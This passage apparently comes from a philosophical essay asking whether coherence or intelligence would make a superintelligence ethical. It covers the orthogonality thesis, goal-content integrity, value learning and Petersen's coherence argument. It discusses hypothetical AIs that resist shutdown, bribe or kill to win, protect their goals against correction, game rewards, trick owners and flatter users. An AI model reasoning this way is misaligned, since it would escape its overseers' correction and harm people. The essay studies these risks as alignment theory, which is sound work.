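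He can also resist Korsgaard's and Gewirth's arguments. He thinks suffering is worth pursuing because of what it is, so he can deny that its value depends on his own humanity. He needs freedom to carry out his plans and will defend it with soldiers, but he doesn't have to claim a right to it.

Kantians reply that Caligula looks coherent only because he stopped reflecting too soon. He treats his desire for others' suffering as a reason, and if he asked what made it a reason, he would eventually have to value his own humanity and then his victims'. Korsgaard responds similarly to her critic G. A. Cohen, who imagines a Mafioso living by a code of strength and honour. She accepts that the code gives the Mafioso real obligations, but thinks that if he reflected fully, he would find a deeper obligation to give up his role.

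A Kantian can also point out that being able to imagine Caligula doesn't prove he is coherent. Someone might think they can imagine a largest prime number, but Euclid proved that there can't be one. There may be a hidden contradiction in Caligula's commitments too. But anyone who understands whole numbers would accept Euclid's premises, whereas Caligula rejects a premise of the Kantian proof. Until someone finds two of his commitments that conflict, calling him incoherent seems to be just another way of saying that he's wrong.

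A Caligula who cared about someone else would be easier to criticise. Ancient writers say that the real emperor adored his sister Drusilla, so he could have asked himself why her suffering mattered and other people's didn't. But he could also have resolved that inconsistency by caring less about Drusilla.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is less sinister. Parfit used him in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that a desire can be irrational in itself. The man isn't mistaken about anything. He knows that an operation will hurt more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, and that he will feel it himself. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

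Parfit objects that the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. The man would have a reason to prefer Tuesday if his sister could look after him then, but he has no such reason.

Parfit could be right about this without refuting the orthogonality thesis, since the man could still plan well. Bostrom similarly argues that even if objective moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might be unable to understand them and still be very good at achieving its goals. Parfit also claims only that one of the man's desires is arbitrary, not that his desires conflict with each other.

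Sharon Street argued in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that imagining such a person's life in detail reveals serious problems. When Hortense books her Tuesday surgery and saves money on the anaesthetic, she already knows she will want to cancel on the day. If she wants the plan to succeed, she has to defeat her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plot and try to escape. Street describes her as at war with herself.

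Hortense could easily lose money this way. Suppose it is Wednesday and she is due to have a mildly painful operation that day. She pays £1 to replace it with a very painful one next Tuesday, which she doesn't mind at all. When Tuesday comes, she pays £1 to change back to the mild one on Wednesday. If she does this every week, she loses £2 a week and never has the operation. She can avoid this by looking ahead, but then she sees there's no point in booking Tuesday unless she can force herself to go.

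Street notes that Hortense could also just pay for the anaesthetic and save herself the trouble. She would then behave much as we do, but for a different reason. Petersen later uses her case to argue that agents need goals that last.

Hortense has this trouble because she changes her mind, as we can see by comparing her with an agent who never cares about Tuesday pain:

| Agent | How much Tuesday's pain matters on Monday | How much it matters on Tuesday | Do the agent's plans conflict? |
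|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Fully | Fully | No |
| Hortense | Not at all | Fully | Yes |
| Someone always indifferent to Tuesdays | Not at all | Not at all | No |

Street's other character, Indy, belongs in the last row. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises Street, explains that Indy changes psychologically every week, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he can feel pain but it doesn't bother him, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He calmly books and undergoes the operation, and doesn't regret it on Wednesday. Street thinks he isn't obviously irrational.

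The post's objection is that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so he is only avoiding suffering like everyone else. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he no longer minded pain. His case therefore doesn't properly test whether caring about the day itself is irrational.

The post offers a better test, in which an agent's indifference depends on his *belief* that it is Tuesday. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will wrongly believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, his choice is, according to the post, as irrational as Parfit thought.

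This is a good objection to using Indy as an answer to Parfit, but it doesn't show that the agent who chooses Tuesday is incoherent. Before, during and after the ordeal, he wants to minimise pain on days other than Tuesday:

$$U = -\sum_{d\,\neq\,\text{Tuesday}} \text{pain on day } d$$

The only reason he protests while he is suffering is that he is wrong about the date. He can maximise the expected value of this function as consistently as anyone else can maximise theirs. If his choice is irrational, it must be for some reason other than incoherence.

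### Whether coherent desires would converge

Michael Smith gives coherence a bigger role in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational, meaning that we had all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires as coherent and unified as possible. He also argues that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If those shared desires were moral, Caligula would have to be either misinformed or less coherent than he seemed.

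Smith is optimistic partly because moral argument has already produced agreement on questions that once divided people, such as slavery. That is some evidence about humans, who have a lot in common to begin with, but much weaker evidence about an agent with completely different desires.

Smith holds that desires can become more coherent when a general desire explains and justifies several specific ones. Suppose someone wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday. A general desire to avoid pain would explain their desires about the other six days, and the exception for Tuesdays would look out of place. Smith can therefore criticise even an agent who is always indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. According to Petersen, Smith concluded in 2009 that there is no clear line between theories that judge only how people reason and theories that also judge what they want.

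A general desire doesn't have to be a decent one. A woman who cares about her own pain and her brother's, but not a stranger's, could unify her desires either by caring about everyone's pain or by caring only about her own. The desires of Caligula and of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser are already about as unified as they could be, since in each case one general desire explains all the others.

Street denies that coherent agents would converge. She and Korsgaard are both constructivists, who hold that an agent's reasons come from its own practical point of view. Korsgaard thinks that every agent's point of view leads to morality, while Street thinks that where it leads depends on the values the agent happens to start with. On Street's view, a coherent Caligula who started out loving only suffering might have no reason to stop causing it.

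*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a worry about relying on reflection at all. If the moral truth is simply whatever we would believe after enough reflection, then reflection could go in any direction, even "maximize bricks!", and would make that direction right just by continuing in it. Smith's convergence claim would remove the worry if it were true, but he would need to show that agents with very different starting points reach the same conclusions.

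To establish that coherence is sufficient for ethical conduct, a defender would have to prove three things:

1. An agent that wrongs people contradicts itself, whatever desires it started with. It isn't enough to show this about people who already care about someone.
2. The contradiction follows from premises that the agent can't coherently reject. "My needs give you duties" doesn't meet this condition, because Caligula can reject it.
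3. The agent can't repair the contradiction without treating people better. If Caligula did claim a right to freedom that he denied to his victims, he could become consistent by dropping his own claim.

The arguments from Kant, Korsgaard and Gewirth all run into difficulty at the second of these. The third is easy to overlook. An agent with circular preferences can break the circle in several places, and an agent whose goals conflict with its principles can resolve the conflict by giving up the principles.

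## Must a superintelligence be able to question its own goals?

A superintelligence would almost certainly be able to ask whether its goals were worth having, since people can do this and it would surpass people in nearly every domain. But being able to judge a goal is different from having a reason to replace it. A paperclip maximiser could work out that its goal was morally worthless and keep pursuing it, unless moral judgements can motivate an agent whatever else it wants.

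Kant, Korsgaard and Gewirth tried to show that an immoral agent contradicts itself. But an agent could give up a bad goal after thinking about it, even if it had never contradicted itself, as long as it saw that the goal was bad and cared about that.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity:

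1. Superintelligent AI could realistically exist, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about what to aim for. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "every river has a bank" and "every bank has a vault" don't show that every river has a vault.

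One way to repair the argument is to use general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon then find the second premise hard to believe, because someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether to go on counting. A generally intelligent agent would keep a bad goal only if it couldn't reflect on it, didn't bother to, never revised it, or revised it without acting on the change. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that intelligent agents *can* change their goals, and it would undermine the orthogonality thesis only if they had to.

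The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both. AlphaGo already plays Go better than any person, and it threatens nobody because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, a system like this would have to step outside the game, as in Omohundro's example of a chess computer that seeks more computing power and electricity so that it can play better. An adult also steps outside the game when she lets a small child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do the first couldn't do the second. They imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts it is supposed to have and not to have, including these:

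| Thoughts it is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone switches me off | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal |

They think the line between the two columns is arbitrary.

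### One kind of intelligence for both premises

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program doesn't need a separate faculty to think about electricity or bribes, because these are further ways to win. The adult who lets a child win has goals besides winning, such as the child's enjoyment. The program can consider as much beyond the board as the adult can, but it judges all of it by the effect on its chances of winning.

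Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. In the weak sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true. In the strong sense, it can come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider every thought in the table, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to believe, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese.

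He suggests that "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" might be false in the same way. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and the number of wins is one of the things held equal, then killing everyone isn't bad. This argument is unconvincing by itself, because people don't use "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", and a superintelligence would know what they meant.

His next reply is better. Suppose "bad" means that an act breaks more of the Ten Commandments, or leaves less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The program could correctly conclude that killing everyone was bad by either definition, and it would still have no reason to refrain, because its only goal is to win at Go.

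Häggström therefore relies on the third of the four ways to keep a bad goal. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goals but would rarely revise them. How often it reflected on them might depend on its design.

### The paperclip maximiser's ethics exam

Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. On this view, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on their conclusions.

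Imagine that a paperclip maximiser takes every ethics exam philosophers can devise. Asked whether it may melt down an occupied hospital for the steel, it explains why this would be wrong, answers the objections, and gets full marks. The next day it melts down the hospital. It remembers its answer and has made no mistake in its reasoning, but it chooses its actions by how many paperclips they produce, not by whether they are right.

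People can also apply a standard that doesn't guide them. A scholar of religion might know what a faith forbids on its day of rest better than most believers do, and still spend the day shopping. An agent needs a standard to evaluate a goal, but it has a reason to replace the goal only if it also cares whether the goal meets that standard.

Moral understanding is weak evidence about motives. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) found that a language model understood ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and took this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But a paperclip maximiser would pass the same test while still pursuing only paperclips.

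Understanding helps more with a different danger, that a machine will take its instructions too literally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't just assume a superintelligence would understand people's intentions so poorly, given how well language models already understand morality. This is reassuring about a machine whose goal is to do what people meant, but not about the maximiser, which understands what they meant but has a different goal.

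### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to promote a goal in the future if it still has that goal. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants her team to win. If she lost that goal, she might join the other side, which would be bad for her team.

Suppose the maximiser makes a million paperclips a year and will run for ten more years. Someone suggests that it switch now to preserving ecosystems. While it is deciding, paperclips are still all it cares about, so it counts paperclips:

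- If it keeps its goal, there will be ten million more.
- If it switches, there will be none.

The ecosystems don't appear in either total. The argument applies only to final goals, and the maximiser would give up mining if recycling scrap produced more paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an AI couldn't judge its goal by a more fundamental standard. Häggström replied that if it did, its final goal had been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier" all along, rather than simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this reply was slightly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal.

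*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) describes a strong version of the argument, in which a maximiser that could foresee a change to its goal would never choose it. Bostrom is more cautious and lists four kinds of exception:

| Exception | Why the agent might change its goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social signalling | Others can see its goals and treat it accordingly | A steel supplier gives credit only to agents that value keeping promises for its own sake |
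| Social preferences | Others care what its goals are | A stronger agent demands that it adopt a different goal |
| Preferences about its own goals | It wants to be a certain kind of agent | It has a final goal of becoming compassionate |
| Storage costs | Part of its goal costs more to keep than it is worth | It deletes a rule about a metal it will almost never find |

Häggström gives an example of the second. A more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser obeys, because that leads to more paperclips.

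None of the exceptions requires the new goal to be morally better. In Häggström's example, the captor could have demanded something cruel instead, and a kind AI might have agreed if enough lives depended on it. The agent that wants to become compassionate does improve, but it wanted to before its goal changed.

People change their goals more freely than the maximiser does. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't yet particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He also notes that people's goals can be inconsistent, which may give them a reason to change some. Coherence reasoning could help someone with inconsistent goals, but the maximiser has only one goal, so it has nothing to reconcile.

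### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but they argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to pursue the goals it currently has. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and refuses a slice on Tuesday. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had.

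A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. The critic says she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something she knows will prevent it.

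Who is right depends on what the agent wants. If Ronya wants cake only on days when she has the goal of eating it, she loses nothing by dropping the goal. But Marian wants the wall to be blue, and it will stay unpainted whether or not she still minds. Another participant in the discussion expressed the difference with two formulas. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time *t*, and $V_t$ the agent's values at that time. An agent could try to maximise either of these:

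$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

The first agent judges the whole future by its current values, so it protects them. The second judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would gladly change its goal to something very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the sky to stay up.

Southan answered that the paper doesn't assume the second kind of agent. It claims only that abandoning a goal isn't a mistake, not that an AI would do it. He also accepted that AIs might protect their goals for other reasons, for example because their developers had made them care about those goals as deeply as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

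Even if the paper is right, being free to give up its goal wouldn't make the maximiser ethical. It might stop making paperclips and start making staples instead.

### When moral beliefs motivate

The story of the exam assumes that an agent can judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If that is impossible, the maximiser couldn't be as I described it. Häggström thinks three things would have to be true for moral insight to rescue us, and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

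1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He is sceptical, but he admits that if all three hold, most of his argument about goal protection fails. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends the similar idea that a mind millions of times smarter than John von Neumann would realise that pleasure was worth pursuing and paperclips weren't. But because of the objections, the post gives the orthogonality thesis about an even chance of being true.

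Philosophers are divided on these questions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung adds that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

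He then argues that even strong internalism wouldn't help. A professor might give excellent moral advice without ever having felt any inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, and is using "ought" as if in inverted commas. They would have to say the same about the maximiser's exam answers, which would change how we describe the answers but wouldn't prevent the loss of the hospital.

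A defender could reply that the maximiser then lacks real moral knowledge, so it isn't a superintelligence. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and the maximiser outperformed everyone in the exam. If real moral knowledge requires caring about morality, his definition doesn't obviously require it.

Bostrom's reasons for thinking that orthogonality could hold even if some beliefs are motivating also apply to the maximiser. It might never form such beliefs, or its mind might be too alien to have any. Or it might be somewhat reluctant to melt down the hospital but want the steel more, much as a smoker can believe she ought to stop but still light another cigarette.

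The smoker example is a problem for anyone who infers the third part of Häggström's tall order from internalism. Internalism can be true if moral judgements provide *some* motivation, but the tall order requires enough motivation to outweigh competing motives.

Müller and Cannon also consider an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation. They ask whether a machine with no motivation at all would be dangerous. That is a fair question, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which is highly motivated to make paperclips. They also suggest that defenders of orthogonality could say that no goal is better than any other, in which case nobody could argue that human extinction was worse than survival. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts that there are objective moral truths but still argues about ethics almost every day.

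An AI that discovered and followed the moral truth might not spare us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would leave the Milky Way to humans.

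There are also possibilities between orthogonality and the tall order. An AI that kept revising its goals might eventually settle on one of a few stable goals, some much better for people than others. If so, its makers would need to start it off close enough to a good one.

### Where a machine's goals come from

Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that denying orthogonality requires very strong claims. If no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal, then a human society with vast resources and a million years could never build such an agent, and no kind of training could produce one. Apart from a few awkward cases that Armstrong excludes, the denial does seem extreme. But his argument is about which machines are possible, and the ones people build may be a small and unusual sample of those.

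The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning in general. If so, superintelligent systems would probably acquire moral abilities as they learn. Dung replies that having moral abilities is not the same as having moral goals. To undermine orthogonality, Railton's supporters would have to show that an agent can't learn certain skills unless it has certain goals.

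Current methods give some evidence that a system could become superintelligent without being able to question its goals. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for some result, and it learns to get more of the reward. Dung notes that systems can become very good at collecting rewards that make no sense. For example, a game-playing program may go round in circles for points instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's skills from any reward. The reward for going in circles probably wouldn't teach a system unrelated skills, such as chemistry.

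Two papers from 2026 take opposite sides. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. But even if the two are connected, the values that go with intelligence needn't be moral, since evolution produced very intelligent people who enjoyed watching executions.

*Architectural Wisdom* uses orthogonality to argue that intelligence doesn't bring wisdom. It observes that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and make things up. This is only modest evidence, because a model that makes things up may lack an ability rather than a good motive. Flattery is stronger evidence if the model knows it is saying something false.

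Goal-content integrity also assumes that the agent knows its final goal. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. A machine with a vague goal would similarly have to work out what that goal was before it could protect it.

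## Petersen's argument that coherence leads a superintelligence to ethics

A superintelligence with a complicated goal might first have to work out what the goal is. Petersen argues that this would lead it to consider what its designers wanted, then what everyone else wanted, and so to behave ethically. He makes a good case that a machine with a vague goal would have to fill in the details, but he is less convincing about why it should base them on what people want, because a machine can work out what people want without being motivated by it.

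Petersen wrote the argument as a devil's advocate after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he tried to rely on principles that Bostrom already accepted. It goes like this:

1. Most final goals are too complicated for programmers to specify in advance.
2. So a superintelligence has to learn the details of its final goal.
3. Learning a final goal means coherence reasoning, in which the agent adjusts its beliefs and goals to fit one another.
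4. A coherent agent's goals must fit with those of its future selves.
5. No sharp line separates future selves from other successors, such as copies, so its goals must fit with theirs too.
6. Its goals must also fit with those of its predecessors, including its designers.
7. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from everyone else's, so its goals must fit with everyone's.
8. Making one's own goals fit with everyone's is ethical reasoning.

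Petersen finds the first five steps in Bostrom's work and adds the rest. Besides coherence, he relies mainly on beliefs about how little separates one agent from another.

### Why a complicated goal has to be learned

The goal "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, as might clips that would snap the first time anyone used them, or clips in a computer simulation. Petersen's most important question is whether something still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips too. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

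Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more. They could show the machine a paperclip and tell it to make things like that, but it would need to know which similarities matter, since the clip has a shape, a history and some dust on its surface. Happiness and justice are harder to define, since philosophers can't agree on what they are even in ordinary language.

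Petersen concedes that some goals might be simple enough to specify. Engineers could describe a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, within fine tolerances, and leave the machine to work out how to make as many as possible. He suspects that a superintelligence couldn't have such a simple goal, because the huge range of means it could use might make the goal more complicated. But he admits that if it could, his argument gives us no protection.

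A goal can also be settled without anyone having specified it. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise paperclips from a million photographs, then build a machine to maximise the program's score. Nobody decided whether a staple counts, but the program gives it a score, say 0.3, so the machine's goal is already settled. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which might not be what its makers intended. Petersen's second step therefore applies only to machines that treat their goals as an open question. Some safety researchers want to build machines like that, but a superintelligence wouldn't have to be one.

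### Hume's dilemma

It isn't obvious how any agent could learn a final goal. Petersen presents the difficulty as a dilemma, which he names after Hume:

- If the agent changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard. That standard was then its real final goal all along.
- If the agent changes its final goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning.

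But people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to prefer cheer to money, he seems to have found a better goal, not just a different one. We could explain this by saying that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but Petersen, following Aristotle, replies that this doesn't tell us much until someone explains what happiness consists of.

Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be more like the basic drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. A hunger striker can refuse to eat but still gets hungry. On this view, Scrooge hasn't changed his final goals, so we can't infer from his case that a machine would change its own.

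Petersen answers the dilemma with *specificationism*, the view that practical reasoning partly consists of making vague goals more exact. Suppose a couple want a good wedding. They find out that the bride's grandmother can't travel and that neither of them likes speeches, so they decide on a quiet lunch in the grandmother's garden. In choosing this means to a good wedding, they have also worked out what a good wedding is for them.

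According to Petersen, the couple don't need a more basic goal to do this. They only need to make their wishes and beliefs fit together, a standard he thinks has enough content to guide them but is too formal to count as a goal. A machine could learn in the same way. If it found out that a certain metal didn't exist, it would have to drop the goal of making clips from it. If it thought stronger, lighter clips would serve its goal, it would have a reason to study materials science.

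In the later paper *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) allows that maximal coherence might be such an agent's true final goal, and that the agent could never learn or revise it. But he adds that nothing could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because an agent needs some wants to make coherent. A couple who wanted to impress their neighbours could reason just as coherently and choose a large hotel and a brass band. So the result of such reasoning depends partly on what the agent wanted at the start.

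### Dewey's value-learning formula

According to LessWrong's page on *value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed a design in 2011 for a machine that learns its goal. The designers would give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single function.

In Bostrom's version, the machine also has a *value criterion*, which describes what would make a utility function the right one. His example is a machine that has to promote whatever values he has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine doesn't know what those values are, but it can make guesses by learning about Bostrom. It would also have a reason not to hurt anyone in the meantime, since doing so might well go against those values.

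If $U_i$ is one of the possible utility functions and $\nu(U_i)$ is the claim that it meets the criterion, the machine's estimate of the value of a possible world *w* is

$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i U_i(w)\,P(\nu(U_i)\mid w)$$

It then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value, given the worlds that the action might lead to:

$$\sum_w P(w \mid a)\,\hat{U}(w)$$

Suppose the machine can make either a trillion tiny clips that can't hold paper or a million ordinary ones. It is almost certain that only usable clips count:

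| Possible goal | Probability that it is right | Value of a trillion tiny clips | Value of a million ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every clip, however small | 1% | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Count only clips that can hold paper | 99% | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Weighted average | | 10,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The machine is 99% sure that the tiny clips are worthless, but it makes them anyway because the less likely goal involves much bigger numbers. Its designers could avoid this by putting both goals on a scale from 0 to 1. The tiny clips would then score 0.01 and the ordinary ones about 0.99. But the formula doesn't specify which scale to use.

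Petersen regards this design as a form of coherence reasoning, because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goal and its goal to decide what to investigate. The design has an advantage over reinforcement learning. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates this with a machine whose owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might aim to hear the word as often as possible, and would then have reason to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what it should do, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

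A value learner could still have a reason to interfere with how it learns its values. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that Dewey's agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would give the utility functions if that future came about. It might therefore prefer a future in which it would believe that an easy goal was the right one. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and compares it to deciding that you never wanted the grapes you can't reach. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this kind of problem arises for some types of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

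Bostrom accepts that even if the machine learns honestly, only its beliefs about its goal change, while its value criterion stays the same. If the note in the envelope describes a cruel goal, learning will make the machine better at being cruel. If the criterion is "do what your designers meant", the machine will respect the designers' wishes, but only because the designers chose that criterion.

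### Weighing the parts of a goal

Petersen doesn't settle exactly how coherence reasoning works, but one account he draws on treats it as a problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, start with a set of elements, such as beliefs, goals and actions. Two elements that support each other have a positive constraint between them, and two that conflict have a negative one. Each constraint is weighted by its strength.

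The agent accepts some elements and rejects the others. It satisfies a positive constraint between two elements by accepting both or rejecting both, and a negative constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent choice maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

Suppose the paperclip machine has already accepted two elements:

- **M:** Make as many paperclips as possible.
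- **E:** The designers want clips that hold paper.

It now has to decide on two details of its goal:

- **U:** Clips must be usable.
- **T:** Clips 20 nanometres long count.

U and E support each other, with an invented weight of 4. M and T support each other with a weight of 2, because the machine can make more clips if tiny ones count. U and T conflict with a weight of 3, since nobody can hold paper together with a clip that small. The machine has four options:

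| What it accepts | U and E (4) | M and T (2) | U and T (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Both U and T | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Only T | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine accepts only U, so it makes usable clips. But if the weight between U and E falls from 4 to 1, accepting only U scores 4, accepting only T still scores 5, and accepting both scores 3. The machine now makes the tiny clips, although it still believes the designers want clips that hold paper.

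If M and E stay fixed, the machine can't satisfy all three constraints, so it does best to break the weakest. It makes usable clips only if the designers' wishes carry more weight than the extra clips it could make. Petersen has to explain why they would, because the method only adds up the weights it is given.

Petersen also describes coherence reasoning as treating nothing as beyond revision. If the machine can reject M and E as well, two options satisfy every constraint and score 9:

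- It accepts E and U and rejects M and T. It makes usable clips and stops trying to make as many as possible.
- It accepts M and T and rejects E and U. It makes as many tiny clips as it can and denies that the designers want clips that hold paper.

These options tie because each accepts everything the other rejects, and swapping what is accepted with what is rejected never changes the score. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) breaks such ties by giving priority to observed facts. This would favour E, an even better result than Petersen needs, if the machine has good evidence of what the designers want. But Bostrom's maximiser gives priority to M. If it gives priority to both M and E, the result depends on the weights again.

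A machine that takes shortcuts can go wrong even with suitable weights. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a quick method that considers the elements one at a time. With M and E fixed and the original weights, a machine that considers U first will accept it by 4 to 0 and then reject T by 3 to 2. If it considers T first, it will accept T by 2 to 0 and then accept U by 4 to 3, so its goal will both include and exclude tiny clips.

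As with checking beliefs for consistency, no known method finds the highest score quickly in every case. Thagard and Verbeurgt give a fast method that guarantees about 88% of the highest possible score, but a high score doesn't guarantee a goal similar to the one that scores highest. If the weight between U and E were 2.2, accepting only U would score 5.2 and accepting only T would score 5. Accepting only T would score 96% as high, but the machine would make useless clips.

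### From future selves to designers

Petersen next argues that a coherent agent's goals must fit with those of its later selves. He uses the example of Hortense, who fights to escape an operation she booked herself. Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity supports the same conclusion.

For software, it may be unclear who counts as a later self. Suppose a machine copies itself onto two computers, and someone then deletes the original. Both copies have its memories and its goal, so there may be no fact about which one is the original machine. Programs could also swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds.

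Bostrom suggests that it may sometimes be better to tell such agents apart by their values than by their bodies or memories. He calls the result *teleological threads*. If both copies go on making paperclips, they belong to the same thread, and for the machine's purposes it has survived. Petersen infers that a coherent machine would treat all its successors in the thread alike, whether future selves or distinct descendants.

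Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's designers. The machine can see that they built it to pursue their goal, just as it builds its successors to pursue its own. So, he argues, it would try to understand why people wanted paperclips, realise that they wanted to hold paper together, and make useful ones.

Goal-content integrity doesn't extend backwards in this way. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that its benefit comes from what future versions of the agent will do, and adopting a predecessor's goal has no such benefit. Similarly, a woman who turns her father's rye bakery into a cake shop may train her apprentice to keep making cakes, and it isn't inconsistent of her not to go back to rye.

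A remark in Petersen's later paper also makes the backward step look doubtful. He writes that evolution imperfectly designed people to reproduce, but that reproduction isn't therefore our one true final goal. He could reply that evolution, unlike a designer, doesn't really have goals. But parents do have goals, and if a couple has a daughter so that she can take over the farm, farming doesn't thereby become her final goal.

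Petersen's reply would be stronger for a machine that doesn't yet know what its goal is. If you find "buy clips" on an old shopping list, you ask yourself what you meant, and you might buy hair clips instead of paperclips. A machine with an unclear instruction might ask its designers what they meant. Petersen writes that learning its predecessors' goals is "highly relevant to" learning its own, and perhaps the same thing. The first claim is plausible, but he needs something closer to the second, because what someone meant can be relevant even to a person who doesn't share their goals, such as a lawyer looking for a loophole in a contract.

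### Blurred boundaries between agents

The designer might be a mad scientist who wants to turn everyone into paperclips. Petersen replies that the scientist has predecessors too, and that the machine will see no sharp line between her goals and other people's, so it will look beyond her to what everyone wants.

Petersen builds on Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, who tried to extend the concern we have for our future selves to other people. The usual objection is that I benefit from a sacrifice for my future self, as when I go to the dentist today and avoid toothache next month, but not from a sacrifice for a stranger. Parfit replied that the difference between one person and another is less deep than it seems. Petersen thinks this would be obvious to a software agent, since it could easily be copied.

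If he is right, an egoist who stopped believing in a deep difference between himself and others might start to care about them. But the egoist might also care less about his own future, since he would have no special reason to look after the person he will be tomorrow.

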